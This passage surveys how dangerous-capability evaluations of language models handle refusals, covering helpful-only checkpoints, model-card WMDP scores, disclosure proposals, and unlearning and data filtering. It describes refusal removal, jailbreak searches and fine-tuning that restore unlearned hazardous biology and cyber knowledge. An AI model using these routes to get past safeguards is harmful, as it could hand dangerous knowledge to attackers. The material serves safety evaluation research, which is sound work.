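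*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the fuller account. They compared a near-final safety-tuned checkpoint with a version that had its refusals removed and another also trained on biology and web browsing. One test has long-form questions about biological threats, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Human experts score about 20% on it. The safety-tuned model scored 0 because it refused to answer, and the model with all the extra training outscored the experts.

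The zero comes entirely from refusals, so it doesn't show what the safety-tuned model knew. The later score doesn't show exactly what the refusals had hidden either, because the model had also gained biology training and web access. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the combination of removing refusals and adding the web browser. Comparing the safety-tuned checkpoint with the one that had only its refusals removed would give the fairest estimate of the refusals' effect.

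None of their other main biology tests drew many refusals. The fully trained model scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI released after o1, on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that papers tend to leave out), but lower on the rest. It also scored below human experts on finding errors in laboratory protocols, where a strong expert scores 54%.

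The study also tested models on simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Without hints, every model scored 0%. The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task, so it failed these because it couldn't do them.

Refusals also determined which version of o3 the researchers used for comparison. They used the helpful-only model for biology and the released model for cybersecurity. The released model refused only 0.7% of the cybersecurity questions, so refusals could lower its score by at most 0.7 percentage points.

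WMDP was not a fair test of the fully trained model because its biology and chemistry questions were in the training data. The model might have scored well only by memorising the answers.

### Grok 4.6 without production safeguards

SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now does business, publishes WMDP scores for its closed models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives these results for two successive models:

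| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on WMDP-Bio | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Correct answers on WMDP-Chem | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Correct answers on WMDP-Cyber | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| Correct answers on the Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusal of the most severe dual-use biology queries | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100.0% |

The Grok 4.6 results are for the final deployed checkpoint. The biology and chemistry tests ran "without production safeguards", but it is unclear what that phrase covers. SpaceXAI says its refusals come from safety training, system prompts and, on some services, filters. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the same three layers. Switching off the filters and the system prompt would leave the trained refusals in place, and SpaceXAI does not say whether it also tested a helpful-only model.

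One result suggests that it did not. The same part of the card reports a 90.7% refusal rate on severe dual-use queries. Tests in that part ran without production safeguards unless SpaceXAI noted an exception, and it noted none for this one. Taken literally, this means the model refused most of these queries even without production safeguards. SpaceXAI may instead have run this test with the safeguards on and not noted the exception.

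The ambiguity makes little difference to the WMDP scores because they are so high. Grok 4.6 answered 90% of the biology questions correctly, so refusals could have lowered its score by at most 10 points.

Safety training makes more difference on harder tests. Grok 4.6's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 47.8% on SpaceXAI's internal companion to the virology test. That test mixes questions a model should answer with questions it should refuse, and SpaceXAI doesn't explain whether refusing the latter counts as correct. The rise could therefore reflect greater knowledge, more appropriate refusals, or both.

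From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, refusals became more common, while the biology and chemistry scores on WMDP fell by no more than chance could explain. This fits the pattern in open-weight models, but it is weak evidence about safety training because Grok 4.6 also had a longer run of other training. That training included a lot of engineering material, which probably explains the 6.9-point gain in cybersecurity, since many WMDP-Cyber questions require reading code. The gain is about six times its standard error if SpaceXAI used the full test. The scores also don't apply to Grok 4.7, which has a new and larger base model according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

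SpaceXAI explains its reasons more explicitly for cybersecurity, saying that production safeguards would mask the model's full capability. Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% without these safeguards on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. In a different test with the safeguards on, it complied with 6.9% of dual-use requests. As in the study by Dombrowski and colleagues, the capability score and the compliance rate come from different questions.

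When other developers' system cards included CyberGym scores measured without safeguards, SpaceXAI used those scores for rival models because refusals would have distorted the comparison. Published results from before safeguards are therefore useful to competitors as well as regulators.

### Beam scored by letter likelihood

Reflection dealt with refusals by using letter likelihood to score all 408 WMDP-Chem questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (section 7.3.2) reports that Beam scored 62.4% and the best model, GLM-5.3, scored 78.2%.

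The gap between Beam's and GLM-5.3's chemistry scores is about five times its standard error, and refusals can't explain it. Beam did refuse more often on a separate set of high-risk biology requests, at 64.6% compared with no more than 35.9% for GLM-5.3. A reader who saw only those refusal rates might have attributed Beam's lower chemistry score to its safety training.

Reflection warns that higher accuracy indicates greater recovery of the tested knowledge, "rather than stronger safety safeguards". The warning is useful because higher scores are better on most safety tests, and some developers reverse WMDP scores to match, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. By the same logic, a high score does not indicate weak safeguards either.

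Reflection calls Beam's chemistry capabilities "limited". That is fair in comparison with the other models, but after a correction for guessing, Beam's score of 62.4% means that it could identify the correct answer to about half of the questions.

The chemistry section does not name the checkpoint that Reflection tested, and it gives no score from before safety training. For Beam, a matching checkpoint from before safety training may not exist, because Reflection trained one model for capability and another for safety, both from the same pretrained checkpoint, and then trained the final model to learn from both. The capability-trained model is probably the closest substitute for a version without safety training. Comparing its letter-likelihood score with those of the pretrained checkpoint and the final model would show whether knowledge was lost during training.

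On Reflection's own safety tests, the safety-trained model's refusal rate for harmful requests rose by about 8% in relative terms during reinforcement learning. Merging it with the capability-trained model then reversed about half of that gain. A score that counts refusals as errors could therefore depend on which of these checkpoints was tested.

### Capability levels in place of scores

Developers also report their conclusions as capability levels, which describe how much a model could help an attacker. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify levels at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". If a model refuses many of the questions, a low score can't show that it falls below such a level. However, readers can't tell from such a definition which version of a Gemini model Google tested.

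Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at level CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which concerns new ones. The card's summary gives no test scores for this judgement and does not identify the checkpoint it was based on.

The summary is clearer about other tests. Anthropic ran its tests of malicious coding and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and still reports a refusal rate for them, the lowest of the models it compared. For a test of covert influence campaigns, it used a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training, so Anthropic treats "without production safeguards" and "helpful-only" as different conditions. The Grok card does not make this distinction.

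Anthropic also sells two forms of the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Running the same biology test on both would show how much the safeguards lower the score, but not how safety training changed the model, because Mythos has been through safety training too.

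OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also opens with a level, describing the model as the company's first to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability (OpenAI, 2026). Such a level summarises a judgement about what a model can do, but readers can't tell from it how often the model refused or how much refusals lowered its test scores.

Missing details about test conditions are a wider problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It found all of them weak in describing elicitation conditions, which are the prompts, tools and other settings a developer uses to draw out a model's abilities.

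Such details matter more now that developers use questions that need written answers, which models refuse more readily than multiple-choice questions. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), an overview of what developers report, lists biology tests that include open-ended troubleshooting of laboratory protocols. It also lists an unpublished test of tacit knowledge, which outsiders can't run on another checkpoint.

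### The case for publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues argue that the results from before and after safety measures answer different questions. The result from before estimates what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, for example because someone stole the model's weights. The result from after estimates what an attacker could get from the product with its safeguards working. They combine the two as follows:

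| Dangerous capability before safety measures | Response to dangerous requests afterwards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuses | Probably safe to offer as a service or release with open weights |
| Low | Complies | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| High | Refuses | May be safe as a restricted service if the developer protects the weights |
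| High | Complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Either result alone is consistent with two rows of the table. For instance, a developer that reports only that its model reliably refuses has not told the public whether a leak of the weights would matter.

The researchers applied the table to the four closed models they tested. If a score of 60% on WMDP-Chem is unacceptably high, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 was potentially safe as a restricted service, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might have been safe even with open weights. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, all four might have been suitable for release, although GPT-4o's weak refusals would still have been a warning for later models.

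The conclusions depend heavily on where the cutoff is set. Claude scored 55%, with a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so its true score could be almost exactly at the 60% cutoff. Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration, not a safety assessment of the four models.

The researchers want developers to test a version that refuses nothing and is otherwise at least as capable as the released model. Developers who train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time don't have such a version, so they would have to make a helpful-only model for the tests. The researchers also ask for standard terms, since labels such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" can describe models that still refuse.

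### Reasons for withholding a result

A developer could object that one result is enough. Safety engineers often make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. If tests show that a helpful-only model lacks dangerous knowledge, the safety case may be complete without a refusal rate. Reliable refusals may also be enough for a model that only ever runs on the developer's own servers.

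Bowen and colleagues reply that the results should also help people plan. Refusal rates for a harmless model show whether the developer's methods are likely to work on a more dangerous successor, and a capability score for a well-guarded model shows how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed. This is a good reason to run both tests but a weaker reason to publish both, because developers could use the results without making them public.

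Security is a more serious objection. A helpful-only model is dangerous to keep, and a company that makes one only to report on it creates a new target for theft. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk. Letter-likelihood scoring would avoid it for multiple-choice tests, because a developer can run the released checkpoint without refusals affecting the result. Written answers would still require a model that responds.

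Attackers could also use detailed results to learn which models are worth stealing and which subjects those models know best. To reduce this risk, the researchers suggest publishing only whether a model crossed a set threshold, or giving the full results to a government AI safety institute, which would then publish a summary. But reporting only the threshold result would hide how much scores differ between versions. If the threshold were 60%, a model that fell from 90% to 65% after safety training would look the same as one that stayed at 90%.

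Some critics doubt the tests because an attacker may get more out of a model than the developer did. Bowen and colleagues accept that scores are only lower bounds and recommend a safety margin. Grading answers reliably is also a problem. In their small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing refusals cut the refusal rate on the 39 dangerous chemistry requests from 80% to 8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 18% to 15%.

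At face value, the model had been refusing questions that it mostly couldn't answer without multiple-choice options. But the grading was unreliable: for a smaller Llama model, the grader recorded 84% of replies as refusals and 18% as correct, which adds up to more than 100%. The researchers trust the multiple-choice scores more, and those hardly changed. A developer that published written-answer scores from before and after safety training, with similar grading errors, could mislead readers about the training's effect.

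### Proposed rules on disclosure

Bowen and colleagues recommend that governments require developers to give approved public bodies their models' capability results from before and after safety measures are applied. They also want government testers to have access to the models as they were before those measures. Without that access, outside evaluators mostly test released models, as the UK's AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit METR had done in the work Bowen and colleagues reviewed.

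California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. It did not explicitly require them to report results from both before and after safety training, although the board it would have created might have asked for both in later guidance.

The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which supplies the detail that the EU's AI Act leaves open, came closer to asking developers for results from before and after safety training. Under Measure 5.2, a developer's report on a model would compare the assessed risk "with and without safety and security mitigations". The draft also called for separate tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests.

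Bowen and colleagues wrote before the Code was final and cautioned that later drafts might drop these provisions, so the draft is evidence of what its authors considered, not what developers must do now. The quoted measure is also narrower than the researchers' proposal. It calls for a comparison of risk, which a developer could base on expert judgement, and does not itself require testing a helpful-only model or publishing its scores.

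Article 92 of the AI Act lets the authorities evaluate a general-purpose model more directly, through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Bowen and colleagues consider this power consistent with their proposal that government testers should have access to model versions from before safety measures were applied.

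## Models put through unlearning, and what later training brings back

A model trained to refuse hazardous questions still has the knowledge it declines to share, so developers have two results to report, one with its refusals in place and one with them bypassed. Unlearning is meant to close this gap by training the finished model further, so that it can't produce a hazardous answer even for someone who gets past its refusals.

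In the open-ended test by Lee and colleagues, the refusal-trained model mostly declined to answer, while the model unlearned with RMU mostly answered wrongly. Wrong answers could mean that unlearning removed the knowledge, or that the knowledge is still in the weights but the model can't use it. The change in the model's score after more training can sometimes show which explanation is right.

### How RMU works

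Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU distorts the activations for hazardous text and is meant to leave them unchanged for other text. Li and colleagues used biology research papers, including those the WMDP questions were based on, and cybersecurity texts from the code-sharing site GitHub as the hazardous text. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The researchers did not train on the test questions because they wanted a method that could remove knowledge of a whole subject using only a limited sample of it.

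They then chose one early layer (the seventh in Zephyr-7B) and a random direction that stays fixed throughout the training. The training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖new(t) − old(t)‖² over the tokens t of the ordinary text

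Here new(t) is the activations at the chosen layer of the model in training, and old(t) is those of an untouched copy. The random direction is u, and c sets how far along it the activations should go. The bars with the exponent mean squared distance. The weight α, which was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, sets how strongly the training keeps activations on ordinary text close to those of the untouched copy.

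Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the target c·u is (6, 5) and a hazardous token's activations are (3, 1), the squared distance between them is 3² + 4² = 25, and training reduces it by moving the activations towards the target. If an ordinary token's activations drift from (2, 2) to (2, 3), the squared distance is 1, but α multiplies it by 1,200, so training moves them back towards (2, 2).

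An earlier version of the method steered a model's activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction did not matter. The method worked because it made the activations large, which seems to prevent later layers from processing them.

These were the results in 2024:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
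| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The hazardous-knowledge scores fell most of the way to the 25% chance level, while general-knowledge scores hardly changed. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, because Li and colleagues had chosen not to unlearn chemistry. The model could therefore still answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost harmless knowledge close to the hazardous subjects. Its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%.

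Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for a jailbreak succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, the jailbreak search used only one prompt per subject. The researchers also acknowledged that a method that changes only three layers might hide knowledge more than remove it.

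### Revealing knowledge and teaching it again

Li and colleagues applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then trained it on hazardous cybersecurity texts. Its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They considered this a problem only for models with public weights, because a company that runs its own model can apply unlearning as the last step before offering it to users.

The recovery doesn't show whether the knowledge had survived unlearning. The model may have relearned the material from the texts used to restore its score, or it may have kept the knowledge in a form that only those texts could make accessible. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using unrelated encyclopedia text in their retests.

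Researchers had already used the number of training steps a model needs to recover unlearned knowledge as a sign that the knowledge was hidden. This requires a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, and it is hard to know how many steps such a model would need. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others.

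For example, a model might give the correct opening years of 100 bakeries before unlearning and wrong ones afterward. The researchers retrain it on 80 of the years and test it on the other 20. One bakery's opening year doesn't help predict another's, so the 80 years can't teach the model the other 20. If it gets those right anyway, they were still in its weights after unlearning. Retraining may work because unlearning made the model answer wrongly about bakery years in general, and retraining on some of them reverses this for all of them.

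The method needs facts that can't be worked out from one another. Deeb and Roger used the years of major twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little overlap, and a version of WMDP that left out questions that tested a skill or shared a fact with another question. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained on four parts and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test part. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, and applied unlearning with RMU, with a method that makes the hazardous text less probable, and with training on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so the experiment also tested whether forgetting carried over between formats.

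They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the model still recovered most of the event years. They also retrained the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

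The recovery rate is somewhat inflated because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% after retraining, an unlearned model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 52.8%, which is 27.8 of the 35 points above chance, or 79%. The accuracies are also uncertain by about 5.5 points. Neither issue changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge had survived.

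To check that their retraining was not teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated birth years for made-up people. A model that had never seen these birth years was retrained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance.

The researchers also tested unlearning after teaching the model the same made-up birth years in a short extra round of training. Two of the three methods removed them fairly well, with recovery rates below 35%, but RMU did not. Knowledge that a model learns late and briefly seems easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining, so a method that succeeds on freshly taught facts, as in other unlearning experiments, may fail on real hazardous knowledge.

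A high recovery rate is strong evidence that a model still has the knowledge, but a low rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact separately, so that recovering one wouldn't help recover the rest. They tried to produce this result by training a model to hide some people's birth years while keeping others, but retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The approach also doesn't work for skills, because training on some coding problems helps with others. This limits its use on WMDP-Cyber, where many questions require reading code.

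Łucki, Wei and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion shortly before in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They found that models put through unlearning were vulnerable to attacks, including brief further training, that should have failed if the information had been removed.

Researchers can also separate hidden knowledge from new learning by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison with 400 questions about fictional authors. The researchers retrained several unlearned models on 40 of the questions, then measured the average probability that each model gave to the correct answers. It rose by 0.05 in a model that had never been trained on the fictional authors, which is the gain from the 40 examples alone. It rose by 0.67 after RMU, by 0.47 after NPO and by 0.15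 after the researchers' own method. The RMU model had therefore kept much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. The smaller rise for the new method is promising, but these were freshly taught facts, the kind that Deeb and Roger found easier to erase.

### Hazardous knowledge moved into removable experts

Unlearning methods such as RMU change the values of a model's parameters but don't remove any parameters, so later training can reverse the changes. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move the hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the model and then delete those parts.

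They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts. A component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for instance, has 256 such experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. The method has several steps:

1. The researchers count how often each expert handles hazardous text and ordinary text. In every layer, they copy the eight experts that hazardous text favours most, and they weaken the originals.
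2. They train the enlarged model on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text can change only the new ones. Ordinary text can change only the original ones and has to manage without the new ones. The training also rewards the router for sending hazardous tokens to the new experts and ordinary tokens elsewhere.
3. They cut out the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

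A company could keep the complete model for approved users and release the cut version to everyone else. The scores of Qwen3.5 at each stage show how much each step contributed:

| Stage | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts added and trained | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| New experts cut out | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Light RMU applied to the rest | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

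The biology score fell by 50.8 points, but only about 20 of those had been lost by the time the experts were removed. RMU accounts for the other 30. Even so, the experts clearly held hazardous knowledge, since putting them back raised the score by 48.4 points. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%.

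Jin and colleagues then gave the models 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and answers. They removed the life-science material from this data, so it should have taught the models very little hazardous biology. They do not mention removing cybersecurity material. They measured how much of the original reduction survived:

share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

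Later training raised the biology score of Qwen3.5 unlearned with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%, so (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1) = 13% of the reduction from 83.2% remained. With removable experts, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, so (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 80% of the reduction remained.

However, Jin and colleagues got the 42.8% by putting the new experts back, fine-tuning the complete model and then cutting the experts out again. The router could keep sending hazardous tokens to the new experts during fine-tuning, so cutting them out removed much of whatever the model had relearned. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have these experts to put back. When the researchers fine-tuned the cut model directly, which is closer to what an outsider could do, its biology score rose to 63.0%.

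The table gives all three results for each model, with the share kept in brackets:

| Model and test | Original | RMU alone | Experts cut out again after fine-tuning | Cut model fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% (13%) | 32.4% → 42.8% (80%) | 32.4% → 63.0% (40%) |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% (3%) | 29.6% → 55.0% (53%) | 29.6% → 64.6% (35%) |
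| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% (36%) | 33.6% → 41.3% (83%) | 33.6% → 55.7% (51%) |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6% | 27.5% → 40.6% (56%) | 28.2% → 27.3% (103%) | 28.2% → 35.9% (74%) |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9% | 35.7% → 51.2% (33%) | 26.3% → 29.8% (89%) | 26.3% → 35.9% (71%) |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8% | 26.8% → 35.7% (63%) | 29.4% → 34.0% (79%) | 29.4% → 35.7% (71%) |

The biology results for RMU are the clearest case of hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning on data without life-science material raised Qwen3.5's score by 34 points and Intern-S2's by almost 45. Neither model could have learned that much hazardous biology from such data, so most of the knowledge must already have been in their weights. Refusals can't explain the low starting scores, because Jin and colleagues used the same evaluation software as Li and colleagues, and by default it scores models on the likelihood they assign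 to each answer letter rather than the text they generate.

Cutting out experts seems to have removed knowledge more durably. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5's cut model directly, its biology score returned to 63.0%, close to the 62.9% it had after the cut and before RMU. Intern-S2's score returned to 64.6%, compared with 64.3% at that stage. These results are consistent with fine-tuning undoing the RMU step but not the cut. Gemma 4's score, however, stayed well below its level at that stage. Nobody has yet applied Deeb and Roger's test to the cut models, and retraining on some of the hazardous facts might bring back more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

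The cybersecurity scores recovered less with every method, and they are harder to interpret because the fine-tuning data may have included relevant material. Removable experts have a smaller advantage on this test. For Gemma 4, the cut model that the researchers fine-tuned directly and the model treated with RMU alone both ended at 35.7%. When the researchers cut the experts out again after fine-tuning, the cut model's score was only 1.7 points lower, about the standard error of the difference.

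The share of a score reduction that remains after fine-tuning is useful only alongside the scores, because it can make a weak method look good. NPO lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and the score was 76.0% after fine-tuning, so NPO kept 106% of a small reduction.

Qwen3.5 also lost more harmless knowledge with removable experts. Its score on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 72.8%. Its overall MMLU score ended at 78.7%, compared with 82.0% for the model treated with RMU alone. The researchers ran each training stage with a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

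### What a model without the knowledge should score

Judging whether unlearning went far enough requires knowing what a model without the hazardous knowledge would score. On WMDP, such a model can score above 25%, the chance level that researchers often use as the baseline.

One reason is that some of the questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, looked through 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. Some were about everyday computer commands. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would guess on 108 questions and answer the other 20 as well as before. Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model they were unlearning, had started at 58%, so its expected score would be:

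(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 30%

The harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest, so the model might have known more than 58% of them. If it knew all 20, the expected score would be 37%. Easley and Farquhar treat the range from 30% to 37% as the target, and their unlearning method reached 37%. They add that the method may not have fully removed the knowledge, only made it impossible for the model to express, and that it does not protect against someone who can fine-tune the model.

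The range depends on one set of judgements about a small sample. The true share of harmless questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, which would put the lower end of the target between about 28% and 33%. Several of the unlearned models in the table above started below 28% on cybersecurity, so they had probably also lost some harmless knowledge or some of their ability to use it.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the hazardous texts used for unlearning contain what WMDP tests. They searched those texts for the longer words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the cybersecurity matches were coincidences, in which the text used the word in an unrelated context. Of five matches that the researchers read closely, only one reflected knowledge that the text could have taught.

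From this, they estimate that the texts cover about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. One in five of 46.1% is closer to 9%, and five matches are far too few for a reliable estimate. The true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third of the test. A word search can also miss knowledge that the texts express in other words.

If the estimate is roughly right, though, the target is very different. Suppose 15% of the questions depend on the unlearning texts and a model knows the answers to all of them. If it forgot only what the texts contain, it would have to guess on those questions, and its score would fall by at most 0.15 × 75, or about 11 points. Qwen3.5's score would fall from 57.6% to no lower than about 46%. RMU lowered it to 27.5%, so RMU must have disrupted far more than the content of the texts.

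Hu and colleagues see this as a reason for caution, because a larger drop can come from disrupting a model's reasoning across a whole subject, including on questions the texts never covered. But Li and colleagues designed RMU to remove knowledge beyond its training texts, because nobody can collect every dangerous document. Whether the extra drop is a success depends on the aim. A score of 46% might be complete forgetting if the aim is to remove particular texts, but the target would be about 30% to 37% if it is to remove a whole area of ability.

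The biology target is also uncertain because a model that knew no hazardous biology but could still compare the options might score well above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Zephyr-7B scored only 31.2% after RMU, so RMU may have damaged the model's ability to read the questions and options as well as its access to the answers.

The written replies of unlearned models also suggest damage. Easley and Farquhar found that models often produced strings of nonsense after RMU. By contrast, in Hu and colleagues' experiment, a model that had never encountered the fictional authors made up a plausible birth date when asked for one.

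The most direct way to find the right target is to test a model that never learned the material. Hu and colleagues could do this because their material was about fictional authors who had appeared only in a late round of training. For hazardous biology, the nearest equivalent is a model trained on filtered data.

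## Models whose pretraining data was filtered

Filtering removes hazardous material from the training text, so the model has little chance to learn it, whereas unlearning is applied to a model that already has. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained one model on unfiltered text and several others on filtered text. The models have the same architecture, training settings and amount of training, and all are base checkpoints with no refusal training. Differences between their scores should therefore come from the filtering of the training text rather than from tuning.

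### Keywords first, then a classifier

The models have 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on a 50-billion-token annealing mixture with more academic papers and instruction data. They stopped there because the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and they wanted to use their remaining compute for filtering.

The filter begins with a list of 6,178 keywords. A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 of the dual-use biology papers published with WMDP, and the researchers dropped those that were also common in general biology papers. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of the keywords, or 8.42% of the 410 million web documents.

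In the second stage, a small classifier screens the flagged documents and clears those that look harmless. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The training data for the "strong filter" model was filtered with only the keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" model was trained on the same web text, but the classifier cleared about half of the flagged annealing documents, so only 4.96% of all annealing documents were removed. To reach 550 billion tokens, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice. Running both filtering stages on all the text would have added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

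### What the filtered models scored

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| WMDP-Bio, 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| WMDP-Bio, 868 robust questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| WMDP-Bio, 1,076 questions in cloze form | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
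| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag (how everyday situations continue) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

(The researchers' own tables disagree by up to 0.7 points on the robust scores, which is too little to affect the comparison.)

Filtering lowered the score on the full WMDP-Bio test by 12.9 and 11.6 points, about six times the standard error. Instruction tuning changed the same score by less than 3 points in the OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 pairs. The drops after filtering show that WMDP-Bio can detect missing knowledge, which makes the small changes after instruction tuning meaningful.

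The general scores hardly fell. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1, so poor general exam ability doesn't explain the low WMDP-Bio scores. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA is harder to explain, but it may come from the changed mix of text.

### Why the filtered models still beat 25%

On multiple choice, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. In cloze form, where a model can't compare the options, their lead almost disappeared. Most of their remaining lead on multiple choice therefore probably came from the options themselves. Always choosing the longest option would beat both filtered models on the full test.

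O'Brien and colleagues found further evidence of this when they tried to reduce the filtered models' knowledge even more. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the annealing mixture, but scores rose on several tests. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing, since false papers can't have taught them the right answers.

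The filtered model may also have some real knowledge. The text left after filtering still contained plenty of ordinary biology, which helps to rule out wrong answers, and the filter will have missed some documents. Cloze scoring might not detect a small amount of knowledge, since even the unfiltered model scored only 36% that way.

For models like these, then, a score of about 40% on WMDP-Bio is consistent with having almost none of the hazardous knowledge. A more capable model might score higher without that knowledge because it would be better at eliminating wrong options. Models treated with RMU often score well below 40%, which is another sign that RMU damages more than their hazardous knowledge.

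Circuit breaking, the suppression method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did but lowered cloze scores slightly less.

### Relearning and recovery

Training on unrelated encyclopedia text had raised scores after circuit breaking but not after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on the hazardous subject, using 305 million tokens of dual-use biology papers over 10,000 steps. These included the papers on which the WMDP-Bio questions were based, so the training material closely matched the test's content.

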